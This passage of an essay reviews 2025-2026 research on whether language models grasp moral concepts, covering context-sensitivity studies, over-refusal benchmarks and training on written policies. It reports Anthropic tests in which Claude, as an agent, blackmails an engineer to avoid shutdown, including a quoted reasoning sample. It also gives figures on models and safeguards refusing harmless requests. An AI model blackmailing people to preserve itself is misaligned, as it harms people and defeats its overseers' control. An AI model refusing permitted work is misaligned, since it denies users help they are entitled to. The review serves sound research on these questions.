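They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own rules allowed. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models on the original task rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some rise was likely anyway, because more general criteria are usually easier to meet.

This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so writing these lists may not require much ability. A model could also list the prisoners' guilt as a consideration and still give both campaigns the same rating. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model can write good lists and still fail in messier settings.

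Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether models can ignore what doesn't matter. They added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories to 1,000 moral cases and asked eight recent models to name the morally relevant features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This suggests that irrelevant material doesn't distract the models much, but it doesn't show whether they notice changes that matter. A model that always answered as if it had read the original wording would do perfectly on this test, even though it would fail the test with the prisoners.

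Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models respond to changes that do matter by editing dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed the hostages to "your family", described the victims' suffering vividly, or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. In 22 models, most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking the rule. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios, the average shifts were similar, at 8 to 12 points.

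So models do respond to changes in meaning. But people responded most strongly to the family tie, while most models responded most strongly to the spelled-out benefits. Models and people also often shifted on different scenarios. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts and people's was 0.40 for benefits, 0.20 for suffering and 0.09 for family. With only 20 scenarios, even 0.40 could be due to chance. Letting models reason before they answered made only a marginal difference.

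Models can also respond to changes that shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Adding a trivial detail, such as mentioning that a conversation took place over breakfast, flipped 6.9 percent of verdicts. Edits to the point of view flipped 21 to 27 percent, although one example of these edits only replaces the forum's abbreviation "AITA" with "Am I at fault".

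Consistent behavior across rewordings is also hard to interpret. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a published scenario in which an AI trader receives an inside tip. Changing names had weak to moderate effects on how often four models broke the rules, while changing the wording and sentence structure had strong effects. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violations in 27,000 reworded trials. These three models may understand well why insider trading is wrong, or training may have taught them to recognize this scenario. Distinguishing these explanations would require a case that involves the same wrong in a different setting.

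A model can reach the same moral verdict as people for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) described a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Five models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but rated whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. A theory of deception depends on motives, so a model could match people's judgments of this doctor but differ from them in a case where the motive decides the verdict.

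### Moral content and irrelevant qualities

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether irrelevant merits such as correct grammar affect a model's moral ratings, as they might if the model had one broad sense of "good". Moral ratings stayed accurate, and the influence mostly ran the other way, from moral content to ratings of grammar and price.

They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were nearly unrelated. Every model in the table rated morality much as people did, and errors hardly affected those ratings. The table shows how closely each model's grammar ratings followed people's grammar ratings, and how closely they followed people's morality ratings, to which they should be unrelated.

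| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, but gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water. The closed models didn't make this mistake.

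Closed models did show an effect for price. Cho and colleagues put a cheap or expensive object in the background of each act, such as a nurse's watch at the kidney donation. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.61 with the object's price and at 0.46 with the morality of the act. This is weaker evidence of confusion, because the study asked for the economic value of each sentence, and a kidney donation arguably has economic value of its own.

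They then found the direction in Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states that separates good acts from bad ones, and reversed the states along it. The correlation between the model's economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral signal had been making those ratings less accurate.

The result fits a similarity model in which "good sentence" and "good deed" share features, perhaps because people use the same word for both. But it doesn't suggest that bad grammar would make a model overlook a harm.

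### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that reacts to surface features is likely to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, which some harm probes also flag. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests for this. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, it pairs safe requests that contain sensitive words, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by reacting to the words alone.

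Recent models rarely fail this test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the test's prompts, but 15.2 to 45.2 percent of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

We would expect this gap if developers had corrected the model's responses to the familiar kind of case and the correction hadn't spread far, as with stored exemplars. But the newer requests may also be closer to real harm, so a model with a good theory might respond cautiously to them too.

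Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model, so they aren't evidence about the model's concept of harm. Anthropic runs such a classifier in front of Claude Opus 5, and it accounted for about half of the refusals across 7,664 test prompts. It blocked 794 prompts, 517 of which the benchmarks label harmless.

Safeguards can also bring back the problem of models refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses against attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The defenses raised refusals on XSTest, which measures this problem, by 8 and 16 percentage points. Refusals on ordinary science, math and coding tasks stayed below 1 percent, so a developer who checked only those tasks would have missed the increase.

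### Correct definitions and failed applications

Making sure that a model knows the definition of harm or deception may not be a sufficient remedy. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but then often failed to use them.

The study measures this with a "potemkin rate", the share of further questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. To answer them, the model must classify examples, produce new ones or edit existing ones. All seven models had high rates on these tasks.

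Producing an example can be hard for reasons unrelated to the concept, since someone may know exactly what a sonnet is but be unable to write one. Failures to classify are more relevant here because they suggest that a model can repeat a definition while sorting cases in some other way.

People's typicality ratings don't always follow their definitions either, as Armstrong and colleagues found with odd numbers. But we usually expect someone who can define a term like "odd number" to apply it correctly. For these models, a good definition was a poor sign that they would apply the word correctly.

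### Training on examples and on reasons

Developers increasingly train models on written policies and the reasons behind them, hoping that these will generalize further than examples of good behavior. OpenAI's version is called deliberative alignment. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the method began with the observation that stronger reasoning models respond more safely when a safety policy is in the prompt. A full policy takes up a lot of space in every prompt, so OpenAI trains the model to identify the relevant policy and reason from it without being shown the text.

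That rationale doesn't show how far the training generalizes, and neither does a single correct refusal. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) trained a small reasoning model in three ways: on plain refusals, on reasoning from written safety codes, and on reasoning from codes combined with example cases. In the paper's printed example, all three versions refused the same harmful request. The versions trained on reasoning also gave a sound explanation, but a model can learn to write explanations just as it learns to write refusals.

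Anthropic has published more informative measurements. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its models. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behavior, but that this behavior might not always match it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. In their tests, Claude works as an agent in a fictional organization and can reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the average rate of misconduct over three such tests.

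| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users, revised to match the constitution | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final revision | 19% |

The difference between 15 and 3 percent is the clearest comparison of examples with reasons, since the AI behaves well in both sets. The responses may still have differed in more than their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better ones by adding instructions about honesty, respect for rules and deference to humans, then removed the instructions before training.

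The advice result is better evidence about unfamiliar cases. In that training, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude had to act. The advice data was about 28 times smaller than the large set of scenarios, but training on it produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training on scenarios like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct on held-out measures, so training on close matches to a test can make a model look much safer than it is.

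In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The model generalized, but it may not have done so by learning reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a different name. The training may have changed which character the model plays more than it changed what the model counts as harm.

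These tests also measure what the model does rather than how it classifies cases. One sample of its reasoning from before the advice training includes the statement that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but ends with a decision to do it anyway. The model had already applied the concept correctly, and after the training its reasoning treats the same fact as a decisive reason not to go ahead. That is an important improvement, but it doesn't show that the model would now recognize an unfamiliar kind of blackmail.

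All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

### What a written policy leaves to the model

Some systems read a policy each time they classify something. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from 2025 that apply whatever policy the user supplies. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, has a level where a model must learn new concepts from the policy to spot violations.

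A model that follows a policy behaves in some ways as if it had a theory. For instance, an instruction to flag any message meant to give the reader a false belief, even if every sentence is true, covers Mary's answer about Valentino without any similar example.

But the model still has to decide for itself whether a message is "meant to give the reader a false belief". Hampton's jury had an exact definition of the crime and still had to judge whether the accused knew that the goods were stolen. If a model's idea of an intent to mislead comes from typical scams and lies, it may follow every step of the policy and still fail to recognize an unusual attempt when it judges intent.

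Suppose a policy has three conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time in familiar cases. If its errors are independent, it gets all three right 86 percent of the time. If its accuracy on each condition falls to 70 percent in unfamiliar cases, it gets all three right only 34 percent of the time. The policy and the reasoning are the same in both situations, but the model applies the words in the policy less accurately in unfamiliar cases.

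A model could also reach its verdict by resemblance and then cite whichever part of the policy supports it. Researchers could check for this by reversing a relevant condition in the policy while keeping the case the same. If the verdict doesn't change, it probably wasn't based on the policy.

Researchers could also combine a policy with the reworded scenarios. For example, a policy might instruct a model to judge campaigns to free prisoners by whether the prisoners are guilty. If GPT-4o-mini then rated the two campaigns differently, the policy would have made its ratings depend on a fact that had not affected them before. A general policy would be a harder test. It might instruct the model to consider whether anyone in the story has done something wrong, without mentioning prisoners or races. To pass, the model would have to identify the relevant difference without being told that it matters,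 such as that one runner took a shortcut and the other just ran the marathon.
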